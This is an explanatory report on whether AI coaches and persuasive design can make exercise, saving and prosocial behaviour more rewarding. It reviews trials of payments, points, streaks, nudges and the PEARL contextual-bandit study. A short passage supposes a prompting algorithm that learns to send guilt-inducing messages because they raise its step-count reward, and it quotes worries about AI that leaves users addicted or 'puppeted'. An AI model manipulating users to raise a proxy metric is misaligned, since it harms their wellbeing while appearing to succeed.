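# Can AI tools make healthy and prosocial behaviour more rewarding? The evidence on persuasive design

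## What would it mean to make good behaviour more rewarding?

Persuasive design means building features into a product to change what its users think or do. Examples include a step counter that plays an animation at 10,000 steps, a language app that counts consecutive days of practice, and a video feed that starts the next clip automatically. Companies have long used such features to hold attention, which they can sell to advertisers. Some technologists now propose using the same methods, with AI added, to encourage behaviour that people endorse, including exercise, good diet, saving and prosocial behaviour. Prosocial behaviour is action intended to benefit others, such as giving, helping or repairing a quarrel. The software includes AI coaches, which guide a person toward a goal; AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for a continuing personal relationship; and the algorithms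 that rank posts in a social feed.

Exercising, saving and apologising all require effort or sacrifice now and bring benefits later, and people do less of them than they say they want to. Whether a tool can close that gap depends on what causes it.

### Why people put off what they want to do

Economists usually explain this by present bias, a tendency to give what happens now extra weight over everything that comes later. In a simple version of David Laibson's 1997 model, a person values a plan at u₀ + β(u₁ + u₂ + …). Here u₀ is how pleasant or unpleasant the plan is today, u₁ and u₂ are the same for later days, and β is a fraction below one.

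Suppose β is ½, and a morning run takes 6 units of effort on the day and brings 10 units of better health later. On Sunday evening, Monday's run is still in the future, so the person halves both the effort and the benefit and values the run at ½ × (10 − 6) = +2. They set the alarm. On Monday morning the effort is in the present, so they halve only the benefit, and the run is worth ½ × 10 − 6 = −1. They stay in bed, but because Tuesday's run now looks worth +2, they resolve to go on Tuesday. Someone with ordinary impatience, who discounts each day of delay at the same rate, may also decide against running, but will make the same decision on Sunday as on Monday, because an extra day's wait reduces the effort and the benefit by the same proportion.

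In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied American gym members who paid a flat monthly fee of more than $70. These members went so rarely that each visit cost them over $17, although a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit. They seem to have chosen the monthly contract because they expected to go more often than they did.

Besides present bias, people may exercise less than they say they want to because they forget, work long hours, or live somewhere unpleasant to run. Some say they want to exercise because it is the respectable answer, when they already do about as much as they care to. The right design depends on the cause. A reminder may be enough for someone who forgets, but it does little for someone who remembers and would rather stay in bed.

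Some prosocial behaviour is unpleasant now but benefits the person later. An apology, for example, may be embarrassing today but preserve a friendship for years. With a donation, most of the benefit never reaches the giver because it goes to somebody else. A tool that encourages giving therefore has to make the giver notice or care about the other person's gain, or reward the giver in another way, such as with thanks.

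### Reinforcement, habit, wanting and enjoying

Reinforcement is the process by which the consequences of an action make a person or animal more likely to repeat it. Edward Thorndike described it in 1898 after shutting hungry cats in crates that opened when the cat worked a latch. The cats got out faster over repeated trials. Later laboratory work showed that reinforcement weakens as the delay between action and reward grows. This is a problem for exercise, because the effort is immediate but the results take months.

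A reward here means anything about an action or its results that makes people more likely to repeat it, such as pleasure, money, praise or relief. For example, an app that makes users anxious about losing a 200-day streak, and lets them end the anxiety by practising, has made practice more rewarding without making it more enjoyable.

An action repeated often enough in a stable setting can become a habit, triggered by the familiar situation with little deliberation. In *How Are Habits Formed* (2010), Phillippa Lally and colleagues asked 96 volunteers to repeat a chosen action, such as drinking a glass of water, after the same daily cue for twelve weeks and rate how automatic it felt. Among the 39 people whose ratings closely fitted the researchers' curve, the median time to get near a plateau was 66 days, and the longest, estimated by extrapolation, was 254. Habit is the main hope for making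 a change outlast the tool that started it, but habits can form and persist whether or not the behaviour is worthwhile. In an experiment that David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues published in 2011, cinema-goers who habitually ate popcorn at films ate about as much week-old popcorn as fresh, though they disliked the stale kind.

The popcorn example also shows that people can keep doing something they do not enjoy. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued from animal experiments that wanting and enjoying depend on partly separate brain systems. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stop seeking food and will starve beside it, yet they still lick their lips at sugar water as healthy rats do. Mice with unusually high dopamine work harder for a sweet reward but show no sign of liking it more. The human evidence is less clear-cut, but the distinction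 matters in practice because a rise in repetitions shows that something is drawing people back without showing that they are glad of it.

### Four routes by which a tool might act

The Monday-morning run, worth −1 when the alarm rings, gives a way to compare what a designer could do about it.

1. Add an outside reward, such as money, points or praise. Two units of it, delivered on the day, turn −1 into +1. A deposit that the person forfeits by staying in bed works on the same principle with the sign reversed.
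2. Bring a delayed benefit forward. If instant feedback lets the runner feel 3 of the 10 units of benefit on Monday itself, the sum becomes 3 + ½ × 7 − 6 = +½.
3. Make the activity itself more pleasant, through company, play or a better fit to the person. If running with a friend cuts the cost from 6 to 4, the run is worth ½ × 10 − 4 = +1. Making the activity easier belongs here too.
4. Only prompt at the right moment. This changes no reward, and a reminder that arrives when the run is worth −1 leaves it at −1. But a run does not cost the same every day. On a free, dry afternoon it may cost 4, and a prompt at that hour can catch a +1 that the person would otherwise have let slip.

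These approaches differ in what remains once the tool is gone. When payments stop, the behaviour is no more rewarding than it was before, unless a habit has formed. Someone who has found a sport they like needs no further help. A tool can also bring a benefit forward, for example by showing a graph of today's steps, but the graph is only a stand-in for health and is rewarding only while the user cares about it.

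Real products combine these routes. For example, the message "Ana is at the park, want to join her?" is a prompt that also offers company. A designer cannot tell from a successful trial of such a product which component caused the effect unless the researchers varied them separately.

### The algorithm's reward and the user's

Computer scientists borrowed the word "reward" from the study of animal learning, which causes confusion because a reward signal in machine learning is a number that an algorithm is built to increase, and nobody feels it. An algorithm that sends walking prompts might use the steps a phone records in the half hour after each message as its reward signal. If messages that make users feel guilty produce more steps than cheerful ones, the algorithm will learn to send more guilt-inducing messages, and the signal will rise while walking becomes less pleasant. The signal can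 also be remote from the user's goal, such as minutes spent in the app. Choosing features because they are predicted to raise a measure of that kind is called engagement optimisation.

A similar confusion affects claims of success, which may refer to use, behaviour or wellbeing. Use is how often people open the product and how long they stay. Behaviour is whether they walk, save or apologise more than they would have without it. Wellbeing is how well their lives go for them, which researchers usually measure with survey scales of mood, life satisfaction or loneliness. One of these can improve without the others. A user may check a step chart ten times a day without walking more. Another may take up walking, find the app unnecessary and delete it, which the company will record as a lost customer. A third may hit every target and be more anxious than before. Use is by far the easiest of the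 three to measure, since the product logs it automatically, but high engagement doesn't show that users' behaviour or wellbeing has improved.

### Fogg and persuasive technology

The idea of designing software to change behaviour is older than modern AI. In the 1990s B. J. Fogg, a psychologist at Stanford University, began to study what he called captology, from "computers as persuasive technologies". His 2003 book *Persuasive Technology* limited the subject to attempts to change attitudes or behaviour without coercion or deception. Some of the early work had prosocial aims. In Fogg's class, Mike Krieger, who later co-founded Instagram, and Tristan Harris, who later became a prominent critic of design that holds users' attention, sketched an app that would prompt people to send photographs of sunshine to friends in gloomy weather.

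In Fogg's 2009 behaviour model, a person acts when they have enough motivation and ability and receive a prompt (which Fogg first called a trigger) at the same time. The easier the action, the less motivation it needs, and a prompt succeeds only when motivation and ability together are above a threshold. Fogg advises making the action smaller instead of trying to increase motivation, so a person who wants to floss starts with one tooth.

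In the example of the run, motivation and ability together determine whether the sum is above zero, and the prompt determines whether the person acts on it. The model is useful as a checklist for designers but loose as a scientific theory, because it has no units for motivation or ability, and after a failed prompt one can always conclude that one of them must have been too low. It also covers only whether an action happens, not whether it does the person any good.

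### What people have claimed for AI coaches

In July 2024, the OpenAI Startup Fund and Thrive Global, Arianna Huffington's behaviour-change company, launched Thrive AI Health to build an AI health coach (Fortune, 2024). In their TIME article, *AI-Driven Behavior Change Could Transform Health Care*, Huffington and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argue that behaviour change is hard but that AI is "uniquely positioned to solve" it through "hyper-personalization". Their coach would learn from the medical data that users chose to share and from their patterns of sleep, food, movement, stress and social connection, and would then offer advice in real time. They also argue that software could make access fairer by giving everyone else something similar to the trainers, chefs and life coaches that wealthy people already have. This is the stronger part of the case, since it requires only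 that software do some of a human coach's work at a much lower price.

The essay also claims that "incentives are superpowers," that they have so far mostly served to stoke outrage and stress, and that Thrive AI Health would create new ones. It does not say what the new incentives would be. Its examples are nearly all well-timed suggestions: swap the third afternoon soda for water with lemon, take a ten-minute walk with your child after the 3:15 school pick-up, start winding down at 10 p.m. before an early flight. The walk does add company, and a quick, cheap recipe in place of fast food makes eating well easier, but the other suggestions don't make the behaviour more rewarding. A prompt could be enough for the essay's busy professional with diabetes, who may simply forget to take medication. The soda drinker presumably already knows that water is an option, so a prompt may not be enough.

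Altman and Huffington cite no trial of an AI coach, and they were writing to launch a product. The technology researcher Jathan Sadowski replied the same month in the ADM+S Centre's *Why an AI health coach won’t solve the world’s chronic disease problems*. He doubted that hyper-personalisation would make this attempt different from earlier ones, and quoted a 2019 World Health Organization report that found many short-lived digital health tools and "limited understanding" of their effects.

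In January 2025 the drug company Eli Lilly announced an investment in the venture and agreed to carry Thrive Global's recipes, relaxation videos and lifestyle advice on its own health platform (Mikhail and Ajemian, 2025, *Arianna Huffington’s Thrive Global inks novel partnership with pharma giant Eli Lilly*). There is little news of the coach itself after that. In October 2026 Thrive Global and the laboratory company Labcorp launched a health test that pairs five measures of heart and metabolic risk with "Microsteps", Thrive's name for tiny daily changes of habit (Pennic, 2026, *Labcorp Partners with Thrive Global to Launch Thrive 5 Health Test*). One of the five, HbA1c, reflects average blood sugar over the previous 90 days. Feedback of this kind is a much more direct measure of health than a step count, but it is much too slow to reward a healthy choice soon after someone makes it. OpenAI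 has also released a health feature, which *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) presents mainly as a way for American users to connect their medical records and Apple Health data and understand them better, a more modest aim than changing what they do.

Huffington's recent writing is more cautious about AI. In *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype*, Huffington (2026) writes that an estimated 80% of chronic disease and premature death comes from how people live, and that AI can personalise nudges but cannot cure all disease while ignoring human nature and free will. She was responding to Dario Amodei, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who had predicted cures for most human disease in roughly five to ten years.

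Amodei endorsed the idea of an AI coach in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his long 2024 essay on what powerful AI could do for the world, but gave it only one sentence, at the end of a paragraph on behavioural treatments for mental illness. He wrote that a coach who "always helps you to be the best version of yourself", studying your interactions and helping you learn to be more effective, "seems very promising". He offered no evidence for this and said nothing about rewards; what he described is closer to teaching. Most of his hope for mental health rests on drugs and neuroscience. The same paragraph also suggests that AI could help patients stick to existing treatments, a narrower idea that would be easier to test.

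In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes how such help could go wrong. He asks whether people could become "addicted" to AI interactions, or be "puppeted" by a system that watches their every move and tells them what to do and say. He writes that the result might be a "good" life that lacks freedom or any pride of accomplishment. A puppeted person could exercise, eat well and apologise promptly, and so would pass any test that measured only behaviour.

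## Do payments, points and streaks change health behaviour?

Researchers tested rewards for exercise, diet and abstinence for decades before anyone added AI, and an AI coach is worth having only if it works better than these cheaper methods. Most trials compare people who can earn rewards with people who get only a step counter, a reminder or ordinary care. Rewards usually increase the behaviour they are tied to, though often only slightly. Their effect after they stop is less clear, and researchers have seldom checked whether participants ended up healthier or happier.

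### Cash, lotteries and losses

The simplest device is a fixed payment for each gym visit or each day above a step target. Present bias helps, because the money arrives at about the same time as the effort. A lottery instead offers a small chance of a large prize, which people often value more than its average payout. *Physical activity after commitment lotteries* describes a trial in which gym members set a goal of two visits a week. For 13 weeks, the organisers drew a €100 winner from everyone in the lottery group. Winners who had missed the goal got only a message telling them what they had forfeited. This design uses fear of regret, as well as the wish to win, to motivate people.

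A loss-framed payment gives people the money at the start and takes some back each time they miss the goal. The sums can be the same as in an ordinary payment scheme, but people tend to mind losing a dollar more than they enjoy gaining one. Mitesh Patel and colleagues compared loss-framed payments with ordinary payments and a lottery in a 2016 trial with 281 overweight employees, whose goal was 7,000 steps a day. One group earned $1.40 for each successful day, another entered a lottery worth about the same on average, and a third began each month with $42 and lost $1.40 for each day they missed the goal. Over 13 weeks, people with no incentive met the goal on 30% of days, compared with 35% for ordinary payments, 36% for the lottery and 45% for loss-framed payments. Only the loss-framed payments were clearly better than no incentive.

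### Points, levels and competition

Gamification means borrowing features of games, such as points, levels and leaderboards. It costs almost nothing, so it matters whether points that buy nothing can replace payments. *Effect of gamification, financial incentives, or both to increase physical activity* (Fanaroff, Patel and colleagues, 2024) reports a year-long trial of this question, called BE ACTIVE. The 1,062 participants had heart disease or a high risk of it, and their average age was 67. Everyone wore a tracker and chose a step goal above their starting level, which averaged about 5,000 steps a day. The control group received a daily text with the previous day's step count.

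The American College of Cardiology's *Incentives Prompt Increased Daily Walking in Patients at Risk for Heart Disease* (2024) describes how the incentives worked. People in the points group received 70 points each week and lost 10 for every day they missed the goal. They went up a level if they finished the week with more than 40 points, which took at least five successful days, and went down a level if they had fewer than 40. The money group received $14 a week and lost $2 for each missed day. Another group had both incentives.

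Over the year, the points group gained 538 more steps a day than the controls, the money group 492 more and the combined group 868 more. Points did about as well as payments that could reach $728 a person. At 18 months, all three groups were walking over 1,500 more steps a day than when they enrolled, but the gap between them and the controls was about 330 to 580 steps. The controls, who had only a tracker, a goal and a daily text, must therefore have gained roughly 1,000 steps. Fanaroff's team did not measure health. They estimated that a 10% rise in steps would lower the risk of death by 6%, but they based this on observational studies, in which people who walk more may also be healthier for other reasons.

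Points have done worse in other trials. In a trial with 180 overweight veterans, *Effect of Gamification With and Without Financial Incentives to Increase Physical Activity* reports no significant gain from a game with social support alone, but about 1,200 extra steps a day when researchers added loss-framed payments. How goals are set also matters. *Advancements and challenges in methodological approaches for game-based health interventions* describes ENGAGE, a trial with 500 people from lower-income neighbourhoods in which the largest increase came when participants chose their own goal and started on it immediately.

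The STEP UP trial, which Patel and colleagues published in 2019, tested three ways of adding other people to a points game. It ran for 24 weeks with 602 overweight employees of the consulting firm Deloitte. Some competed in groups of three on a weekly leaderboard, some worked in teams of three in which one member's steps counted for everyone each day, and others had a friend or relative who received progress reports. Competitors increased their daily steps by 920 more than the controls did, those with a supporter by 689 more, and team members by 637 more.

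*Persuasive Design in a Digital Mindfulness Intervention* (Idrees, Kraft and colleagues, 2025) tested whether similar features would keep 312 university students engaged in a mindfulness course, which is less convenient than walking. One group saw their progress displayed as growing skills, another received automated encouragement styled as peer support, and a third took the plain course. They completed on average 2.69, 2.76 and 2.52 modules respectively, differences small enough to be due to chance. The students with peer support did write more daily diary entries, another measure of use. Most of the students who dropped out did so in the first week, when they had little accumulated progress to display.

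### Fifty-three programmes in one gym chain

Trials like these are hard to compare because they differ in their participants, goals and length. Milkman, Gromet and colleagues dealt with this by testing 53 four-week programmes and a control group at the same time, among 61,293 members of an American gym chain (*Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, 2021). In the basic programme, according to Penn Today, members planned their workouts, got a text half an hour before each one and earned points worth about 22 cents a visit. The other programmes added to this version or changed it. *Forgoing earned incentives to signal pure motives* reports that the average member of the scheme earned $2.04 in total.

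Of the 53 programmes, 24 clearly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%. These gains were small in absolute terms. Collins (2022) points out in *Megastudy scepticism* that the control group averaged 1.48 visits a week, so the increases amount to between 0.14 and 0.40 extra visits a week, or at most one extra workout every two and a half weeks.

That programme paid a bonus worth 9 cents to members who came back after missing a planned workout. Jordan News' *Receiving a tiny monetary reward at the right moment* puts its gain over the basic version at about 16%, compared with 14% for paying $1.75 a visit. There is reason to doubt that such a small bonus did this much. Each programme had only about 1,000 participants, and Collins calculates that the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.32 visits or more, nearly the whole gap between the best programme and none. The best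 of 53 noisy results will usually owe something to luck. It is also hard to explain, except by luck, why a version of the bonus worth 225 points did worse than the one worth 125. Everyone in the study had joined a gym and signed up for a programme to build exercise habits, so the results may not apply to people who do neither.

### Streaks and treats

The return bonus is close to the reverse of a streak. A streak resets to zero after a miss, so people have more to lose the longer they continue. Some evidence suggests that this structure works. In a 1996 experiment, John Roll and colleagues paid 60 smokers to abstain for five days. Once they had stopped, smokers whose payments rose with each success and reset after a lapse were less likely to resume smoking than those who earned a fixed amount. The structure is weaker after a reset, because people have little left to lose. Jackie Silverman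 and Alixandra Barasch found in 2023 that people were less likely to continue an activity after a log highlighted a broken streak than after it showed an intact one. A return bonus rewards people for resuming at this point. Companies also use streaks simply to retain customers, and assessing that use requires different evidence.

Temptation bundling pairs a chore with a treat that is available only during the chore. This makes the chore more pleasant, and it requires little from the designer if the person already wants the treat. Katherine Milkman, Julia Minson and Kevin Volpp tested it in a 2014 study of 226 people at a university gym. Participants who could listen to gripping audiobooks only at the gym initially went 51% more often than the controls. Those who had the audiobooks on their own devices and were only encouraged to save them for the gym went 29% more often. The effect shrank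 over the weeks, especially after the Thanksgiving break. When the study ended, 61% of participants chose to pay for gym-only access to audiobooks, which suggests that many valued the restriction.

### Paying people to stay off drugs

Contingency management applies the same principle to addiction, with more money and much stricter checking. Patients regularly give urine or breath samples, and each drug-free sample earns a voucher or a chance at a prize. Programmes often raise the reward with each consecutive drug-free sample. *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder* (Bolívar et al., 2021) reviewed studies in which patients could earn around $10 to $15 a day, according to Psychiatric News (2021).

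Bolívar's team carried out a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Researchers often express this estimate in standard deviations, meaning the difference between two groups divided by the normal spread of the measure. They usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. For abstinence from stimulants such as cocaine, the effect was 0.70, so about 76% of the patients offered rewards did better than the average patient without them. Of 22 studies, 18 found a significant benefit. *Contingency management for treatment of substance use disorders* (2006), an older meta-analysis by Prendergast and colleagues that also covered alcohol and tobacco, found an effect of 0.42.

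These are among the largest effects of any reward for health behaviour, and no medicine is approved for stimulant addiction. Contingency management may also reduce deaths. The University of Michigan's *Fewer deaths seen among veterans in incentive-based drug recovery* describes a study in which Lara Coughlin and colleagues matched 1,481 veterans who received contingency management for stimulant addiction with 1,481 similar veterans who did not. Within a year, 27 veterans in the first group had died, compared with 46 in the second. After statistical adjustment, the risk of death was 41% lower in the first group. However, the study did not assign veterans to treatment at random, and those who agreed to regular drug tests may have been more determined to recover in ways that medical records do not capture.

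### Half a million users of a step app

Commercial apps reach far more people than clinics but pay them far less. Carrot Rewards, a free Canadian app that began as a partnership between a company and public health agencies, paid users 4 Canadian cents for each day they met a personal step goal. Nguyen, Faulkner and colleagues (2025), in *Can fitness apps work long term?*, analysed 516,818 of its users in Ontario. These users averaged 6,035 steps a day over the week or two that the app measured before offering any reward. Their daily average was 468 steps higher after six months, 464 higher after a year, 416 higher after 18 months and 242 higher after two years.

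The study has no randomised control group, so these figures compare people's activity with their own earlier activity. In BE ACTIVE, the same comparison would have made the rewards' effect look about three times as large as it was. The app also had step data after two years for only 38% of the users who joined in spring 2017. People who gave up walking had little reason to keep using it, so they may be missing from the later figures.

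The results for different kinds of user are even harder to interpret. After two years, people who began below 5,000 steps a day had gained 1,986, while those who began above 10,000 had lost 3,969. Regression to the mean would produce a pattern like this even if the app had no effect, because people who were unusually inactive in their first week will seem to improve later, and those who were unusually active will seem to decline. Nguyen and colleagues think their statistical adjustments and the length of the starting period make this explanation unlikely. But a week or two is short, and we would expect regression to the mean to cause large shifts in opposite directions at the two ends.

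Better evidence comes from December 2018, when the company withdrew the daily payments to save money and left only weekly rewards. Users who joined in spring 2017 and had daily payments for their whole first year were up 595 steps at 12 months. Those who joined in spring 2018 and lost the payments partway through were up only 80. Both groups started in the same season, so the weather is a less likely explanation. The earlier group may have been keener, but even 4 cents a day seems to have made some difference. It was still too expensive for the governments involved, and the app closed in June 2019.

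At 12 months, people with app data in fewer than a quarter of the possible weeks showed a larger gain (1,041 steps) than regular users (473 steps). The infrequent users may no longer have needed the app, or they may have opened it only in weeks when they had walked a lot.

### What remains when the rewards stop

The most common objection to all these schemes is that the behaviour stops when the rewards do. Three of the step trials kept counting steps after the rewards ended, so we can check this directly.

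| Trial and reward | Extra steps a day during rewards | Extra steps a day afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| BE ACTIVE, points | 538 | 460 |
| BE ACTIVE, money | 492 | 328 |
| BE ACTIVE, both | 868 | 576 |
| STEP UP, competition | 920 | 569 |
| STEP UP, supporter | 689 | 428 |
| STEP UP, team | 637 | 126 |
| Veterans, points with support and money | about 1,200 | 564 |

Every gain had shrunk by follow-up, but five of the seven groups kept more than 60% of theirs. Only the combined group in BE ACTIVE and the competitors in STEP UP still had a statistically significant lead over the controls, so researchers often report such results as a failure to last. But a gain of 460 steps that narrowly misses a strict threshold is weak evidence that the effect persisted, not evidence that it disappeared. The follow-ups lasted between two and six months, and participants in BE ACTIVE still wore trackers and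 received daily counts, so part of the programme was still in place.

In the month after the gym megastudy's four weeks of rewards ended, only 8% of the programmes still had a measurable effect. That is four programmes, and chance alone could produce one or two. Inverse's *Habit Forming* lists them as the return bonus, messages about the growing popularity of exercise, gym-only audiobooks and help with planning workouts. Results were better in Ontario, where people used the app for longer. Users who joined in spring 2017 were still 375 steps above their starting level at two years, after losing the daily payments but keeping the weekly ones. A study with matched controls is less encouraging. Nguyen and colleagues report that 20,052 Japanese baseball fans with a walking game gained 574 steps a day at three months and held the gain until nine, but were no different from non-users from the tenth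 month. They still had the game, so its novelty may have worn off.

In addiction, where relapse is common after any treatment, *Long-Term Efficacy of Contingency Management Treatment Based on Objective Indicators of Abstinence* (Ginley, Pfund and colleagues, 2021) combined 23 randomised trials that tested patients' urine up to a year after the rewards had ended. The odds of abstinence were 1.22 times as high as with other treatments, with a margin of error from 1.01, almost no benefit, to 1.44. If 40% of the comparison patients were abstinent, for example, about 45% of those who had received rewards would be. An earlier meta-analysis, *Follow-up treatment effects of contingency management and motivational interviewing on substance use* (2017), found a significant effect at three months but at no later follow-up. Much of the benefit is therefore temporary. But many of the comparison patients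 in the 2021 analysis were receiving good therapy, so a small advantage over them still matters. Longer treatment also gave better long-term results, which fits the idea that a habit needs time to form.

### Can rewards spoil enjoyment?

The other main objection is that rewards can do lasting harm. According to the overjustification hypothesis, people rewarded for something they already enjoy may come to see the reward as their reason for doing it, and lose interest when it stops. In the best-known experiment, published in 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised a certificate for drawing to nursery-school children who already liked to draw. A week or two later, with no certificate on offer, these children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had received no reward or an unexpected one.

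Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments of this sort in 1999. Expected, tangible rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on the activity by 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations, depending on what earned the reward. Praise increased it by 0.33, and unexpected rewards had no effect. The harm was substantially weaker when researchers asked people how interested they were instead of watching what they did, according to the summary of the results in *How to deal with the unmotivated medical student in small group sessions?*.

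Judy Cameron, Katherine Banko and W. David Pierce disputed the general conclusion in 2001, after combining the results of 145 experiments. They agreed that rewards could reduce interest in an enjoyable task if people expected them and got them regardless of how well they did. But rewards increased interest in dull tasks, and rewards for reaching a standard could also increase interest. A 2026 review, *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, reports that the average effect was indistinguishable from zero across 65 datasets from people with intellectual and developmental disabilities.

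The two sides disagree less than it seems about someone who dislikes running, because there is little enjoyment for payment to spoil. Promberger and Marteau (2013) observe in *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* that almost all the experiments used simple tasks such as puzzles and drawing, often with young children. Exercise and abstinence, by contrast, take effort, and the people on these programmes have usually failed to keep them up unaided. If payment had destroyed their motivation, they should have ended up doing less than people who had never been paid, but none of the groups in the table did, and nor did the addiction patients. In a 2009 study by Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy, students paid to visit the gym eight times in a month continued to go more often afterwards, and the increase came from those who had not gone regularly before.

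Rewards risk crowding out motivation in people who already enjoy exercise, but the trials mostly leave these people out. Nguyen and colleagues suggest crowding out as one possible reason for the steep decline among Ontario's most active walkers, but regression to the mean explains it at least as well. They did not measure motivation, and most of the other trials also counted only steps, visits or clean samples.

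### The nudge literature and its missing studies

Many health apps offer little or no reward and rely on nudges, which change how a choice is presented without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. Common examples are reminders, messages about what other people do, and preselected options. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) combined 447 estimates from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If that estimate is right, nudges are about as effective as paying people to stay off drugs, and much cheaper.

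The difficulty is publication bias. If twenty small teams test a useless nudge, one or two may get an impressive result by luck, and journals are most likely to publish those. Small studies need a large effect to reach statistical significance, so if failures go unpublished, the literature will contain many small studies with large effects, as the nudge literature does. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, estimated how many results were missing and corrected for them. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04, or to 0.11 when they used only the most precise estimate from each study. It fell from 0.31 to 0.01 for health and from 0.32 to zero for prosocial behaviour.

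Their title is stronger than their overall result. In the main analysis, the data were about as consistent with a small average effect as with none, and in the analysis of precise estimates, the data favoured an effect by roughly three to one. The evidence against an average effect was strong only for some kinds of nudge, mainly those that only give people information. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) reported averages between −0.01 and 0.08 using three other corrections. It stressed that nudges vary greatly and that a few, such as well-chosen defaults, work reliably.

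Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a recent reply, challenges the correction methods' assumption that true effects are spread evenly around their average. Under that assumption, a shortage of negative results is evidence that researchers have hidden many. But perhaps most nudges do almost nothing, a few do a lot and hardly any backfire, in which case there would be few negative results to hide. A method without that assumption gives an average effect of 0.37, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60, among nudges that push in the intended direction.

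The reply is right that an average near zero does not make every nudge useless, but it does not show how often a new nudge will succeed. Complete sets of trials, including unpublished ones, are better evidence of that. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the full records of two American "nudge units", which had run 126 trials with 23 million people. In their 2022 paper, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. Differences in what the trials tested explain part of the gap, but DellaVigna and Linos attributed most of it to selective publication.

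An app maker choosing a nudge from the published literature should expect a small improvement and can seldom know how long it will last. *Digital nudging techniques for behaviour change in lifestyle medicine* (Taniar, King and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 52 studies of digital nudges for health. Most of the studies were short. Half concerned food, about a quarter concerned exercise, and none tried to improve people's relationships.

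## How does an algorithm learn which prompt gets a person moving?

Nudges may do so little on average partly because everyone gets the same one at the same time. A suggestion to go for a walk is no use to someone who is driving, and little use to someone who has just been for a run. A just-in-time adaptive intervention is a programme that uses data about a person's current state to decide when and how to prompt them. In the simplest kind, designers write the rules in advance, such as suggesting a walk after an hour of sitting. But Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) point out in *Personalized HeartSteps* that theories of behaviour are rarely precise enough to settle which message to send and when. Many researchers therefore let an algorithm learn this by trial and error.

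### How a contextual bandit chooses a message

The usual method is a contextual bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts has to divide their coins between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might be better. A contextual bandit has the same problem, but before each choice it gets some information that the best choice may depend on. It picks an action, records the result and uses it to improve later picks.

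*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes PEARL, a 60-day trial in which Google tested a contextual bandit on users of Fitbit, its activity tracker. The algorithm chose one pop-up message a day for each user based on the information available beforehand, called the "state". This included the user's age, their answers to 20 survey questions about obstacles to exercise, their average steps and trend over the past week, the day of the week, and the messages they had recently received.

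The algorithm then picked one of 12 actions, each combining one of six themes with a delivery time of 6 a.m. or 3 p.m. The themes were the user's ability to be active, planning, the benefits of activity, making it a priority, physical surroundings, and other people. The app randomly selected a message on the chosen theme from a stock of about 155, most written by behavioural scientists and some by a language model.

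The reward signal was the relative change in a person's steps from their average before the trial to the 24 hours after the message. Weekdays and weekends had separate averages. For example, if a user averaged 5,000 steps on weekdays before the trial and took 6,000 in the 24 hours after a weekday message, the signal was (6,000 − 5,000) / 5,000 = 0.20.

A simpler algorithm could keep an average signal for each action among users in similar situations, and one result could change its next choice. Suppose planning messages at 6 a.m. have averaged 0.05 over 40 deliveries, and ability messages at 3 p.m. have averaged 0.04 over nine. Planning is the best guess so far, but today the algorithm tries the ability message, and the signal is 0.20. The new average for ability is (9 × 0.04 + 0.20) / 10 = 0.056, so it becomes the best guess for tomorrow. The user may just have had a long day of errands,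 in which case later results will probably bring the average back down.

PEARL's algorithm replaced these averages with a statistical model made of many small decision trees. The model predicted the signal for each of the 12 actions from the user's state, and Google refitted it every week on data from everyone in the group. A user's next message therefore depended heavily on how similar users had responded.

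An algorithm that always followed its best guess would never have tried the ability message in the example. PEARL's algorithm followed its best guess with a probability of 0.7 or 0.8 and otherwise picked at random from all 12 actions. It used 0.7, to experiment more, when different versions of the model gave different results. (The paper first defines this number as the chance of a random pick, but then says that lowering it increases experimentation, which is true only if it is the chance of following the best guess.) At 0.7, the algorithm chooses its best guess on 72.5% of days, because the random pick sometimes lands on it too, and each of the other 11 actions on 2.5%.

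This leaves far more data on the messages the algorithm sends most often than on the rest. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to results from rarely sent messages. If a message had a 2.5% chance of being sent and a proposed new policy would send it 72.5% of the time, each of its past results counts 29 times when the algorithm estimates how well that policy would do. These estimates are right on average, but a few lucky days can have a large effect on them.

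### What PEARL found

The researchers randomly assigned 13,463 American adults to four groups and analysed 7,711 of them. The control group got no study messages, though everyone kept Fitbit's ordinary reminders. The second group got randomly chosen messages. The third got messages chosen by a fixed rule based on the survey; for example, people who reported trouble with planning received more messages about planning. The algorithm chose the messages for the fourth group.

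| Group | Daily steps before the trial | Change in month 1 | Change in month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No study messages | 5,660 | +390 | +289 |
| Random messages | 5,594 | +467 | +353 |
| Survey-based messages | 5,615 | +440 | +354 |
| Learning algorithm | 5,606 | +676 | +490 |

The control group also walked more, but its members had volunteered for a study of walking that ran from late winter into summer. In a regression analysis, the algorithm's group gained 296 more steps a day than the controls in the first month and 210 more in the second. By comparison, points that couldn't be exchanged for anything added 538 steps a day over a year in the BE ACTIVE trial, but its participants were older people at risk of heart disease.

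The comparison with random messages is the better test of learning, because both groups got a message every day from the same stock. The algorithm's advantage was 218 steps in the first month, which is unlikely to be due to chance. In the second month, it was 147 steps, with a margin of error from about 15 fewer steps to 310 more.

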